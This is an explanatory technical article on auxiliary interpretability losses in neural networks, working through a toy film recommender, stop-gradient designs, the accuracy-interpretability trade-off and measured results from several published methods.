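# Auxiliary interpretability losses, their cost in predictive accuracy, and stop-gradient designs that limit it

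## What an auxiliary interpretability loss is and how it changes a model

A neural network learns by reducing a number, the loss, that measures how badly it does its task. An auxiliary interpretability loss is a second number that designers add to the first during training. It is low when the network's internal representation, or an explanation computed from it, matches features a person understands, such as the genre of a film or the presence of a beard in a photograph. Designers add it because networks that predict well usually rely on internal quantities nobody can name. The second loss makes predictions worse in some designs but hardly does in others, and much of the difference depends on which parts of the network it can change.

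A film recommender is an example small enough to work through by hand. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe the standard design. Each film and each user has a vector, a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers. To predict how far a user's rating will lie above or below the film's average, the system multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, which gives their dot product. A learned vector of this kind is usually called an embedding. Training sets the entries, and while some turn out to track something obvious, like comedy versus drama, others are "completely uninterpretable". Such a list doesn't tell a user why the system suggested a film, and an explanation in terms of genre would be more useful.

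### One step of gradient descent

Suppose the vectors have only two entries. A film has the embedding z = (0.5, 1.0) and a user has the vector p = (1.0, 0.5), so the predicted rating is 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.0 star above average. The user rated the film 2.0 stars above average, so the squared-error loss is (2.0 − 1.0)² = 1.0.

A model's weights are the numbers that training can adjust. Here the embeddings are weights, while in a deeper network, layers of weights compute the embedding from the input. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight rises. For the film's two entries, the slopes are −2 times the error times p, or (−2, −1). Both are negative, so raising either entry lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way against its slope. With a step size of 0.1, z becomes (0.7, 1.1), the prediction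 rises to 1.25 and the loss drops to 0.56. (The user's vector would also move, but it stays fixed here to keep the arithmetic short.) Koren and colleagues repeat this step over all the known ratings, with an added penalty on large vectors. They call the penalty's strength λ, which is unrelated to the λ used below.

In a network with many layers, backpropagation computes the slopes by starting at the loss and working backwards. At each operation, it applies the chain rule of calculus, multiplying the slope arriving from the loss side by the operation's own slope. The Stanford course slides by Nerrise (2026), *An Exercise in Backpropagation*, also include the rule that when a value feeds two later computations, the slopes that come back from them add up.

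### Two losses on one embedding

Write x for the input and z = encoder(x; θ) for the shared embedding, where θ stands for the weights that produce it. In the recommender, x is the film's identity number and θ is the table of film vectors. A prediction head with weights φ turns z into a prediction; in the recommender, φ holds the user vectors. An interpretation part with weights ψ turns z into an explanation, and here ψ holds one vector per genre, in the same space as the films. Training minimises the total

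L = L_pred + λ L_int

where L_pred is the prediction loss, L_int the interpretability loss and λ the loss weight. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, describe the same layout for networks that learn several tasks at once, with one shared representation and a separate function for each task. They call the weighted sum of losses a common compromise that is valid only when the tasks do not compete, and they propose a different method in its place.

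The blog post *Learning through Auxiliary Tasks*, from Unsupervised Thoughts, reserves the word "auxiliary" for tasks that serve only to improve the main one. In its example, Rich Caruana and his colleagues trained a model to identify pneumonia patients likely to survive. They also trained it to predict lab results, which nobody needed, and errors on the main task fell by 5 to 10%. An interpretability loss is different because the designer wants the explanation for its own sake and may accept a somewhat higher L_pred to get it. Setting λ to zero gives back the ordinary recommender, and raising it gives L_int more influence over the weights it reaches.

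Which weights those are follows from the chain rule:

∂L/∂φ = ∂L_pred/∂φ

∂L/∂ψ = λ ∂L_int/∂ψ

∂L/∂θ = (∂L_pred/∂z + λ ∂L_int/∂z) · ∂z/∂θ

The prediction head learns from L_pred alone, since φ does not occur in L_int, and the interpretation part learns from L_int alone. Both losses depend on z, so by the branching rule the encoder's parameters θ receive the sum of two gradients. L_int also affects the head indirectly, because φ has to fit the encoder's embedding, which L_int has helped to shape.

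Suppose the film in the example is a comedy, the comedy vector is ψ = (0.5, 0.0), and L_int is the squared distance between z and ψ, which starts at 1.0. With λ = 0.5, the interpretability term contributes slopes of (0, 1) for the film's two entries. Adding these to the prediction slopes of (−2, −1) gives (−2, 0). The two gradients cancel in the second entry, so that number doesn't change. A real system has to handle films of several genres. The recommender AMCF, introduced in *Explainable Recommendation via Interpretable Feature Mapping and Evaluation of Explainability* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2020), does so by comparing each film's embedding with a weighted mix of genre vectors.

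### Stop-gradient

An operation called stop-gradient can remove the second term from the encoder's sum while still allowing training on L_int. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) gives the usual definition. Stop-gradient is the identity in the forward computation, sg(z) = z, and has zero partial derivatives in the backward computation, so gradient descent treats sg(z) as a constant. The documentation of JAX, a numerical library for Python, gives an example using the function x², which has the value 9 and the slope 6 at x = 3. With a stop-gradient around x, the value is still 9 but the slope is 0.

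The corresponding method in PyTorch, the most widely used library for neural networks, is detach. By the description in PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.detach*, it returns a tensor that never requires a gradient. In the recommender the change takes one word:

`loss = pred_loss(head(z), rating) + lam * int_loss(z.detach(), psi)`

The call changes neither the value of L_int nor the gradient ψ receives at that step. It affects only θ, which now receives only the prediction gradient. The table shows the toy model after one step of size 0.1 under each arrangement, again with the user's vector fixed.

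| | Film embedding z | Comedy vector ψ | L_pred | L_int |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | (0.5, 1.0) | (0.5, 0.0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| λ = 0, prediction only | (0.7, 1.1) | (0.5, 0.0) | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| λ = 0.5, open loss | (0.7, 1.0) | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| λ = 0.5, stop-gradient on z | (0.7, 1.1) | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.56 | 1.04 |

"Open loss" here means an interpretability loss whose gradient reaches the shared weights. With the stop-gradient, the film's embedding moves exactly as it would with no interpretability loss. The comedy vector still moves towards the film's embedding, but L_int ends up higher than under the open loss because the interpretability loss no longer moves the embedding towards the comedy vector. This is one step on one rating, so it doesn't show where a full training run will end.

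Researchers used stop-gradients to send different losses to different weights well before anyone applied them to genres. The model of van den Oord and colleagues compresses images and sound using a fixed-size set of code vectors, and its loss has three terms. Two of them measure the same distance, between the encoder's output and the nearest code vector. One applies the stop-gradient to the encoder's output, so it updates only the code vectors, while the other applies it to the code vector, so it updates only the encoder.

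### Three aims that are easy to confuse

The term "interpretable recommender" can mean any of three things, and a design that achieves one may not achieve the other two.

They may want the embedding z itself to be legible, with film vectors close enough to genre vectors that a person inspecting z can tell what kind of film it represents. That means changing z, through either an open loss or a constraint on how the network is built. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the second route under the name interpretability by design. It treats interpretability as a matter of degree, since even networks built this way are not completely or immediately understandable.

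They may instead be happy with the embedding as it is and only want an explanation of it. The genre vectors are then fitted to the film vectors, which are not adjusted to match the genres. A stop-gradient does this during training, and post hoc methods do it afterward. In both cases the explanation is approximate. It might describe a film as mostly comedy and leave a remainder that has no name.

A stricter requirement is that the rating depend only on genres. Concept bottleneck models work this way, first predicting named concepts and then predicting the target from those concepts alone. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, call a prediction representation-interpretable only if it derives exclusively from interpretable units of information. They distinguish this from whether a person can follow the function that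 makes the prediction. In their example, a model's last layer is a simple linear function that anyone can follow, but it takes the answer from a single unnamed neuron in which the network has stored the class label, so the reason for the answer is still hidden.

The toy recommender shows how much these aims can differ. After the open-loss step, the film sits at (0.7, 1.0) and the comedy vector at (0.5, 0.1), leaving an unexplained remainder of (0.2, 0.9). The predicted rating is 1.2 stars above average. The comedy vector contributes 0.55 of that and the remainder contributes 0.65, so "you will like it because it is a comedy" accounts for less than half of the prediction, even though L_int has gone down. L_int measures a distance between film and genre and does not include the user's vector, which determines how much the remainder affects the rating.

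### Why accuracy and interpretability need separate measures

Accuracy is easier to measure than interpretability, because we can record the model's error on ratings it has not seen in training. The final value of L_int is an unreliable measure of interpretability, since it can fall without any explanation getting better. For example, halving every film and genre vector and doubling every user vector cuts the squared distance to a quarter, but all the predicted ratings stay the same and the genres explain exactly what they explained before.

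A usable measure of an explanation must be separate from the training objective. Pan and colleagues score predicted ratings by root-mean-square error, and score explanations by how many of a user's favourite genres appear among those the model ranks highest for that user. Debot and Marra study models with a side channel that carries extra information past the concepts, and count how often the prediction stays the same when they disable it. The two explanation scores measure different things, and neither suits every purpose. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging work on the internal mechanisms of networks (attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability) and warn that current practice rewards explanations that are persuasive rather than faithful.

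Each trained model can be plotted as a point on a plane, with accuracy on one axis and interpretability on the other. Sener and Koltun define one solution as dominating another if it is at least as good on every loss and better on at least one, and a solution as Pareto optimal if no other solution dominates it. The accuracy-interpretability frontier is the set of models that are Pareto optimal on these two measures. A model on the frontier can improve on one measure only by getting worse on the other, while a model below it could still improve on both.

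Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, plotted the frontier between capability and interpretability for language models trained on Python code with most of their weights held at zero. They measured capability by pretraining loss. To measure interpretability, they cut the model down to the smallest circuit that could still do each of 20 simple coding tasks, then averaged the number of connections left. At a fixed model size, making the weights sparser moved the model along the frontier, giving smaller circuits but a worse loss. Making the model larger improved the frontier itself, so a trade-off measured at one size need not hold at another. They caution that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability, and they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

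Interpretability can also increase the compute needed for training. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) reports that, at 1.3 billion parameters, its architecture takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an ordinary transformer of similar capability, which it calls an "interpretability tax." A comparison of models at equal accuracy would not show this difference unless it also measured compute.

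The obvious way to trace the frontier for a model with an auxiliary loss is to train it repeatedly with different values of λ. *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data* (2026) reports such a sweep for a network that predicts outcomes in a blood cancer, with an added loss term that aligns the network with a simpler, interpretable model. As the weight on the added term increased, that term fell steadily and the prediction loss rose slowly, with most of the change between weights of 0 and 1. Test accuracy stayed comparable to the baseline and was sometimes slightly better, so the apparent effect on prediction depends on whether one measures loss or accuracy.

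*Multi-Task Learning with Multi-Task Optimization* (2024) notes that a weighted sum of losses works well when the frontier is convex, but when it isn't, a sweep can miss good compromises because no value of λ produces them. The scale of the gradients also affects the trade-off, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. If one team measures L_int as a sum over films and another as an average, the same λ of 0.5 will affect the shared embedding by very different amounts.

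## Why an interpretability loss can lower predictive accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether making a model interpretable has to lower its accuracy. *Improving Explanations* (2026) summarises the two positions. One is that explainable models predict worse because they are simpler. The other is that the trade-off exists in theory but seldom shows up in practice, largely because there is no objective measure of interpretability. An interpretability loss can lower accuracy by removing information that the prediction needs, moving shared weights away from the values that predict best, taking up capacity, or training the network on wrong labels. A given model may have all of these problems or none.

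### Information the concepts leave out

The clearest case is a concept bottleneck model, which predicts from its concepts alone. Write Z for the embedding, C for the concepts the model computes from it, Ŷ for the prediction and Y for the true answer. The mutual information I(Y;C) is the number of bits by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y, on average. Because the model computes C from Z, and Ŷ from C,

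I(Y;Ŷ) ≤ I(Y;C) ≤ I(Y;Z)

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) bases this on the data processing inequality, by which processing a signal can discard information about Y but can't add any. The right-hand inequality is strict when the embedding contains information about Y that the concepts lack (I(Y;Z|C) > 0). The left-hand one is strict when the concepts contain information about Y that the prediction lacks (I(Y;C|Ŷ) > 0).

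For example, suppose a catalogue holds equal numbers of old comedies, new comedies, old dramas and new dramas, and a user likes everything except the old dramas. An embedding that identifies which of the four kinds a film belongs to determines whether the user likes it, so I(Y;Z) is the whole uncertainty in Y, 0.81 bits. If the only concept is genre, the user is certain to like a comedy but has a 50% chance of liking a drama. That leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty, so I(Y;C) is 0.31 bits, and the best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. The lowest average log loss, a common prediction loss for yes-or-no answers, rises from 0 to 0.5 bits, an increase equal to I(Y;Z|C).

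Accuracy is less closely tied to mutual information than log loss is. A model that answers "likes it" for every film has I(Y;Ŷ) = 0, but it also scores 75%, because knowing the genre never makes another answer more likely to be right.

A prediction function that is too simple can also lose information between the concepts and the prediction. Suppose Y is the square of a concept whose values are distributed symmetrically around zero. The best-fitting straight line is then flat, so the prediction is the same for every input and contains no information about Y. But a badly fitting function doesn't always lose information. A sloping line would also predict Y poorly, yet one could recover the concept from its output and then calculate Y. Barbiero and colleagues therefore claim too much when they say that the left-hand inequality is strict whenever the permitted functions exclude the best one.

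In the film example, adding the period of release as a concept would close the gap entirely. The model loses accuracy because its list of concepts is incomplete, and how much this matters depends on the task. It matters a great deal for next-word prediction. When Barbiero and colleagues trained a small language model to predict from 623 concepts alone, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was more than ten times that of an ordinary model.

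With an auxiliary loss, the prediction head still reads z directly, so predictions don't have to pass through the concepts. The inequalities matter only when λ is very large. As λ grows, an open loss pulls each film's vector onto its mix of genre vectors, until two films with the same genres have the same embedding and the head can't distinguish them. At moderate λ the films remain distinct, so any drop in accuracy must have another cause.

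### Competing gradients

At the embedding that minimises L_pred + λL_int, the slopes of the two terms cancel:

∇L_pred = −λ∇L_int

Unless both gradients happen to be zero at the same point, L_pred still has a slope there, and a small move would improve the prediction. To find out how much this costs, start from the embedding z* that minimises L_pred alone. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of L_pred at z*, which describes its curvature, and let g be the gradient of L_int at z*. For a small shift d,

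L_pred(z* + d) ≈ L_pred(z*) + ½ d′Hd

L_int(z* + d) ≈ L_int(z*) + g′d

where the prime marks a transpose. The first line has no term proportional to d because L_pred is flat at its own minimum. Adding λ times the second line to the first, and setting the derivative with respect to d to zero, gives Hd + λg = 0, so d = −λH⁻¹g. Substituting this back gives

rise in L_pred ≈ (λ²/2) g′H⁻¹g

fall in L_int ≈ λ g′H⁻¹g

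L_pred rises with the square of λ while L_int falls in proportion to λ, so the first reductions in L_int raise L_pred very little. At λ = 0.01, L_pred has risen by about 0.005 for each unit by which L_int has fallen. Further reductions raise L_pred more. By the cancellation condition above, once training has settled at a given λ, the next small reduction in L_int raises L_pred by λ times that reduction.

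Suppose an embedding has a single entry z, with L_pred = (z − 3)² and L_int = (z − 1)². The weighted sum L_pred + λL_int is smallest at z = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ). As λ grows, this point moves from 3, where L_pred is smallest, towards 1, where L_int is smallest.

| λ | z | L_pred | L_int |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 0.05 | 2.90 | 0.009 | 3.63 |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 0.444 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 2.778 | 0.11 |

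Here g = 4 and H = 2, so g′H⁻¹g = 8. For λ = 0.05, the approximation gives a prediction loss of 0.010 and an interpretability loss of 3.60, close to the exact values of 0.009 and 3.63. By λ = 0.5 it is no longer accurate, giving a prediction loss of 1.0 when the exact value is 0.444.

All of this concerns training loss, and accuracy on new data may not change in the same way. Unsupervised Thoughts describes the extreme case, in which the auxiliary loss is the exact negative of the main one and λ = 1, so the gradients cancel everywhere and the network learns nothing. Usually the gradients conflict only partly. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, distinguish conflict in direction, where the angle between two gradients is large, from conflict in magnitude, where one gradient is much larger than the other.

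Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ForkMerge*, tested whether gradients that point in conflicting directions explain lost accuracy. They used DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles, with one style as the target task and the rest as the auxiliary task. From the same half-trained network each time, they took one gradient step on the weighted sum of the two losses and measured the effect on validation performance. The effect was not strongly correlated with the angle between the gradients, and the harm was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed. The pattern was similar when they replaced the auxiliary task with a penalty on large weights, which engineers use to reduce overfitting even though it often opposes the prediction gradient.

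Mueller and colleagues reached a similar result on a wider range of image and language tasks. More conflict was associated with worse optimisation but had little or no correlation with performance on new data. Networks trained on several tasks generally finished with a higher training loss than networks trained on one, but some did better on the test set. Neither group studied interpretability losses, but their explanation doesn't depend on the second loss's purpose. The λ² formula predicts training loss reasonably well but is a poor guide to accuracy.

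### Capacity, labels and loss scale

Two losses are more likely to compete when the embedding is small. If a film vector has 20 entries and L_int ties 15 of them to genres that hardly affect ratings, only five remain for everything else. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) describes the general problem that shared parameters end up at a compromise when two tasks need different representations. With enough entries, each loss could use separate ones and the conflict would disappear. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models reach a better frontier, although they varied sparsity and did not add a loss.

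Even when a network can represent an accurate and interpretable solution, training may not find it. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, give an example from logic. Suppose a rule of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions joined by "and", fits the data perfectly. No polynomial-time algorithm can learn a rule in this readable form unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. If the learner may instead return a long conjunction in which each part joins three conditions with "or", it can find a good fit in polynomial time. The readable rule is just as accurate, so any loss of accuracy comes from the difficulty of finding it.

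Wrong concept labels harm prediction further, because L_int then pulls the embedding towards the wrong target. In the one-number example, if a labelling error moves the target of L_int from 1 to −1, twice as far from the best value for prediction, the prediction loss at λ = 0.5 quadruples from 0.444 to 1.778. Barbiero and colleagues note that most concept models train on the exact scores that annotators gave, although getting the order of the examples right would be enough. The stricter target leaves the network less freedom, and they say it hurts performance when the labels are noisy or incomplete.

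Noise of this kind is common when the labels come from another model. Barbiero and colleagues made copies of an image, each redder than the last, and used three vision-language models to rank them by redness. The models disagreed with one another in most cases, and they often disagreed with the true order. Two of the models could give different answers depending on which image in a pair came first.

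The scale of the losses matters most early in training. The genre vectors are random at first, so L_int pulls the films towards arbitrary points. If its gradient is much larger than the prediction gradient, it will mostly determine how the embedding changes. This would do no lasting harm in the one-number example, because gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches the same minimum from any starting point. But a deep network can reach many different solutions, and the early steps can affect which one it reaches.

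An experiment by Mueller and colleagues suggests that early damage can last. They trained a network to classify pictures of clothing alongside a second clothing task with randomly shuffled labels. The second task lowered accuracy on the first, and the gap was already visible when the training loss was more than a thousand times its final value and persisted to the end. They did not vary the scale of the losses, so the experiment doesn't isolate scale as a cause. Methods such as GradNorm rebalance gradient sizes during training, but *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* calls this treating symptoms, since it leaves open whether the two tasks are compatible.

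### When the cost is zero or negative

The derivation for small λ assumed that L_pred curves upwards in every direction around its minimum. If L_pred is nearly flat in some direction, the embedding can move a long way in that direction while L_pred rises only slightly. If the prediction loss in the example were 0.01(z − 3)², then with λ = 0.5 the embedding would settle at about 1.04. L_int would fall from 4 to 0.0015, and L_pred would rise by only 0.038.

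The film recommender has some flat directions, in which its vectors can change without affecting its predictions. For example, applying the same rotation to every film and user vector preserves all the dot products, and so all the predicted ratings. Training can therefore rotate the whole space until comedies lie along a chosen comedy axis, without losing accuracy. This works only if the user vectors can move too, but the one-step calculation in the previous section held them fixed.

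A rotation changes the weights but not the predictions. A different argument starts from models that do make different predictions but are about equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models f in a class whose training loss is within a tolerance θ of the best one:

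L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ

where f̂ is the model with the lowest training loss. If this set is large, it is likely to contain a model that is also interpretable. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states the other side of the argument: a trade-off arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one.

Semenova and colleagues make "likely" precise for a simple class of models contained in a complex one. If at least one simple model is nearly as good as the best complex model, then with high probability the lowest training error in the simple class will be close to the lowest true error in the complex class. In one illustration, the complex class has 100,000 models, 1% of them nearly optimal, and the simple class is a random sample from it. A sample of 526 models is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are nearly optimal, the sample must have 5,156 models.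 The researchers admit that nobody would choose a simple class at random, and they also prove a version that assumes the loss is smooth and every complex model has a simple one close to it.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains that the fraction of good models tends to be larger in simpler model classes, because adding complexity creates bad models faster than good ones. As Semenova and colleagues allowed more complex models on 52 public datasets, the best training error first fell and then levelled off, while the fraction of good models shrank.

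When the Rashomon set is large, an auxiliary loss with a very small λ can favour the most interpretable of the models that predict equally well. But training may not find that model, because the set can consist of several separate regions, and gradient descent that starts near one of them may never reach an interpretable model in another.

An interpretability loss can improve accuracy when data are scarce. The model that minimises the weighted sum has the lowest L_pred of any model whose L_int is no higher than its own, so the added loss works like a constraint. Dziugaite and colleagues analyse such constraints by dividing a model's error into approximation error and estimation error. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the permitted class, and a constraint can only raise it or leave it unchanged. Estimation error is the extra error from having to choose a model using limited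 data, and a constraint may reduce it. Standard upper bounds on estimation error scale roughly with the square root of the ratio of the class's complexity to the number of examples. With little data, the fall in estimation error can outweigh any rise in approximation error, but with plenty of data there is little estimation error to remove, so any rise in approximation error lowers accuracy.

Their analysis assumes that the set of interpretable models does not depend on the training data. A recommender that learns its genre vectors from its training ratings violates that assumption, so the result applies to it only loosely.

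Networks can also learn misleading shortcuts from training data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites a network that read chest X-rays partly by the word "portable" printed on the image, which referred to the equipment, not the patient's lungs. A loss that ties the embedding to medical findings might make the network rely less on such shortcuts, but it doesn't remove them. More generally, Jiang and colleagues found that an auxiliary task helped when it brought the training data closer to the test data and tended to hurt when it moved them further apart. For some pairs of tasks, a moderate λ improved performance on the main task and a large λ reduced it, while for others every positive λ reduced it.

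### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She mainly criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become more explainable. The chart has no units on its axes and did not come from any data. Her evidence comes mostly from tables of records with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past offences. On data about New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct errors in the data. Three if-then rules predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs. These comparisons involve separately built models, so they show that accurate and interpretable models exist for such problems, but not that adding L_int to a neural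 network will find one.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why such models should be common under two conditions. Outcomes must be noisy enough to produce many equally good models, and simple functions must be able to approximate complex ones well. She concedes that the Rashomon effect may be weaker when outcomes are not noisy, as in computer vision, where a picture of a chair always contains a chair, and in language.

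The analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues also suggests that a constraint helps less when a large class of models can reach almost zero error, because the estimation error of that class can shrink much faster as data accumulate. Even so, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports image networks with built-in interpretability that matched the accuracy of unconstrained ones, so vision isn't a clear case of interpretability lowering accuracy.

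Language fits her division less well. The opening of a sentence rarely determines the next word, so next-word prediction is noisy, yet very large networks do far better at it than simple models. Noise alone therefore can't be enough for simple models to match large networks, and language must fail her second condition. Film ratings fall in between. They are noisy, but a film's identity number is not a meaningful feature, so the system has to learn a useful representation from the ratings.

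Barbiero and colleagues claim more broadly that the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is "an artefact of model design". They keep a predictor that uses only concepts and add a residual channel to supply what the concepts miss. A stop-gradient keeps the residual from changing the concept predictor. In their experiments, this closed most of the performance gap between a concept-only language model and an ordinary one.

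The claim is consistent with the information inequalities because the residual reads Z directly, bypassing C. It depends on counting a model as interpretable if an interpretable predictor can be extracted from it. Barbiero and colleagues also require that the output change only when the concepts do, and they say the combined model meets this requirement. The concept predictor does meet it, but the combined prediction does so only if the residual adds nothing beyond the concepts, in which case there was no gap to close. When the residual was switched off, their language model's perplexity returned to roughly that of the concept-only model. If the whole prediction must rest on named concepts, the model still loses I(Y;Z|C), and only better concepts can reduce that loss.

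## Measured effects on accuracy, by kind of loss

Researchers who added an auxiliary interpretability loss have measured rises in accuracy, falls, and differences too small to separate from chance. Theory doesn't settle in advance which will occur. The comparison is most informative when the baseline is the same network, tuned the same way, with λ = 0. It should also cover several random seeds. A seed fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples, and runs that differ only in the seed can differ in accuracy by several tenths of a percentage point. The best evidence about interpretability is a score that wasn't used in training.

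### Penalties on interactions between features

An additive model predicts by adding up one function per input feature, so a person can understand it by looking at one graph for each feature. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, pushes an ordinary network f towards this form. Take two data points x and x̃, and swap their values of feature i to make two new points, x⁽ⁱ⁾ and x̃⁽ⁱ⁾. Then compute

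Q_i = f(x) − f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(x̃⁽ⁱ⁾) + f(x̃)

For the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), Q_i is 0 − 1 − 1 + 2 = 0 for the additive function x₁ + x₂ and 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 for the product x₁x₂. Q_i is zero for all pairs of points and all features exactly when the network is additive. L_int is the average of Q_i² over random pairs and features. In a model of house prices, a low L_int means that moving north changes the predicted price by about the same amount at every longitude.

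Di Cecco trained a small network on house prices in 20,433 Californian neighbourhoods, with three seeds for each λ, and used the same network at λ = 0 as the baseline. As λ grew, the average Q_i² on test data fell from 0.86 to about 0.0001 and the mean squared error rose from 0.370 to 0.470. This means the share of price variance the network explained fell from 72% to 64%.

Nearly all of that increase in error came from removing the last 9% of the interaction. At λ = 0.1, the penalty had removed 91% of the interaction and raised the error by only 0.008. Removing the rest raised it by another 0.092, more than a hundred times as much per unit of interaction. The test error followed the same general shape that the λ² approximation in the previous section gives for training loss.

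The interpretability score is the same quantity that the loss trains, measured on new data. This is less of a problem than usual because Di Cecco proves that a score of zero is equivalent to additivity, though additivity may not be the kind of interpretability a reader wants. The result also depends on the data. On a small wine data set, a moderate λ improved both accuracy and additivity with every seed, and on three sets of clinical records, every additive method Di Cecco tried beat the unrestricted network. Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis of constraints allows for such gains.

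### Sparsity and smoothness terms on attention masks

Image classifiers offer another kind of explanation, a mask that marks the parts of the picture the network needs. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train one network to produce a mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and another to classify the image. Where M is low, random noise replaces the image:

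x_masked = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ noise

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The classifier, a standard 18-layer network called ResNet-18, learns to label both the whole image and the masked one. Three interpretability terms join these two prediction losses, all with equal weight:

L_sparsity = KL(Beta(α_f, β_f) ‖ Beta(0.2, 0.5))

L_smoothness = mean squared difference between neighbouring values of M

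L_consistency = mean squared difference between the embeddings of the masked and whole images

The sparsity term fits a beta distribution to the mask's values and measures its divergence from a target distribution. The target has most of its values near 0 or 1 and a mean of 0.29, so the mask has to hide most of the image. The smoothness term discourages speckled masks, and the consistency term trains the classifier to represent an image the same way with and without its hidden parts.

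Formby and colleagues removed loss terms one at a time on CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes. They computed an insertion score for each mask by adding pixels back to noise, most important first, and averaging the probability of the predicted class as they were added. A high score means that the mask ranks the useful pixels first.

| Terms in the loss | Accuracy, whole image (%) | Accuracy, masked image (%) | Insertion score |
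|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 75.00 | 75.03 | 27.8 |
| All but sparsity | 74.92 | 74.92 | 27.4 |
| All but smoothness | 74.60 | 67.33 | 58.9 |
| All but consistency | 72.98 | 65.26 | 59.2 |
| All but masked classification | 72.63 | 61.26 | 58.6 |
| All terms | 73.81 | 67.19 | 61.1 |

Without the sparsity term, the masks were almost uniformly white, so the masked image was essentially the whole image. This helped accuracy but made the masks useless as explanations. Adding the term more than doubled the insertion score and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on whole images and 7.7 points on masked ones.

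The other two terms had smaller effects. In Formby and colleagues' own figures, the smoothness term lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on whole images and 0.1 on masked ones, although they credit it with better predictions. The consistency term raised accuracy by 0.8 points on whole images and 1.9 on masked ones.

These runs use the same architecture and loss weights, but the paper reports no seeds. A drop of 1.1 points is 111 of the 10,000 test images, so the smaller differences may be chance, but the 7.7-point drop is too large for that. The insertion score is not a training loss, although the classifier is exposed to the same kind of noise in training.

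The sparsity term depends only on M, so its gradient reaches the mask network but not the classifier. The prediction from the whole image does not use the mask. If the 1.1-point drop is real, it arose indirectly, because the same classifier also had to learn from images with most of their content missing.

On five tasks, including three in medical imaging, the full method scored 0 to 1.7 points below a baseline ResNet-18 (the same classifier without a mask network) on whole images, and 0.6 to 8.4 points below it on masked ones. The masked predictions did better than the baseline in one test where masking should help. When Formby and colleagues pasted objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, onto unrelated backgrounds, accuracy was 60.0% with masks and 57.2% for the baseline.

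In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), increasing the weight of an explanation loss left median accuracy across seven disease categories roughly unchanged, but accuracy varied more from disease to disease.

### Local-fidelity terms

Some explanations describe how a prediction would change if the input changed slightly, usually with a linear model that approximates the network near that input. Such an explanation is faithful only if the network is close to linear there, and a local-fidelity loss trains the network to meet this condition.

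An early version, ExpO, comes from Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*. For each training example x, the method samples m nearby points x′_j, fits the best linear model β_x to the network's outputs, and penalises what the linear model misses:

L_int(x) = (1/m) Σ_j (f(x′_j) − β_x · x′_j)²

Plumb and colleagues trained the same networks with and without this term on seven regression data sets, 20 times each. Test error fell significantly on three data sets and stayed about the same on the other four. The largest relative drop, from 0.001 to 0.000002, came on data where the true relationship is almost linear, so the term pushed the network towards the right answer. On a separate task, predicting deaths in hospital, the term had no effect on accuracy, while a version that needs less computation and varies one feature at a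 time lowered accuracy slightly.

Explanation error fell by at least about 25% everywhere and often by more than half. This score is close to the quantity the network was trained to improve, since both measure how well a linear model fits the network near a point. Plumb and colleagues therefore also tested how well the explanations helped people raise a predicted house price by a set amount, changing one feature at a time. The 54 participants kept in the analysis needed 8.0 steps on average with the ExpO network and 11.5 with the ordinary one. Few studies of interpretability losses have such direct evidence that the explanations became more useful.

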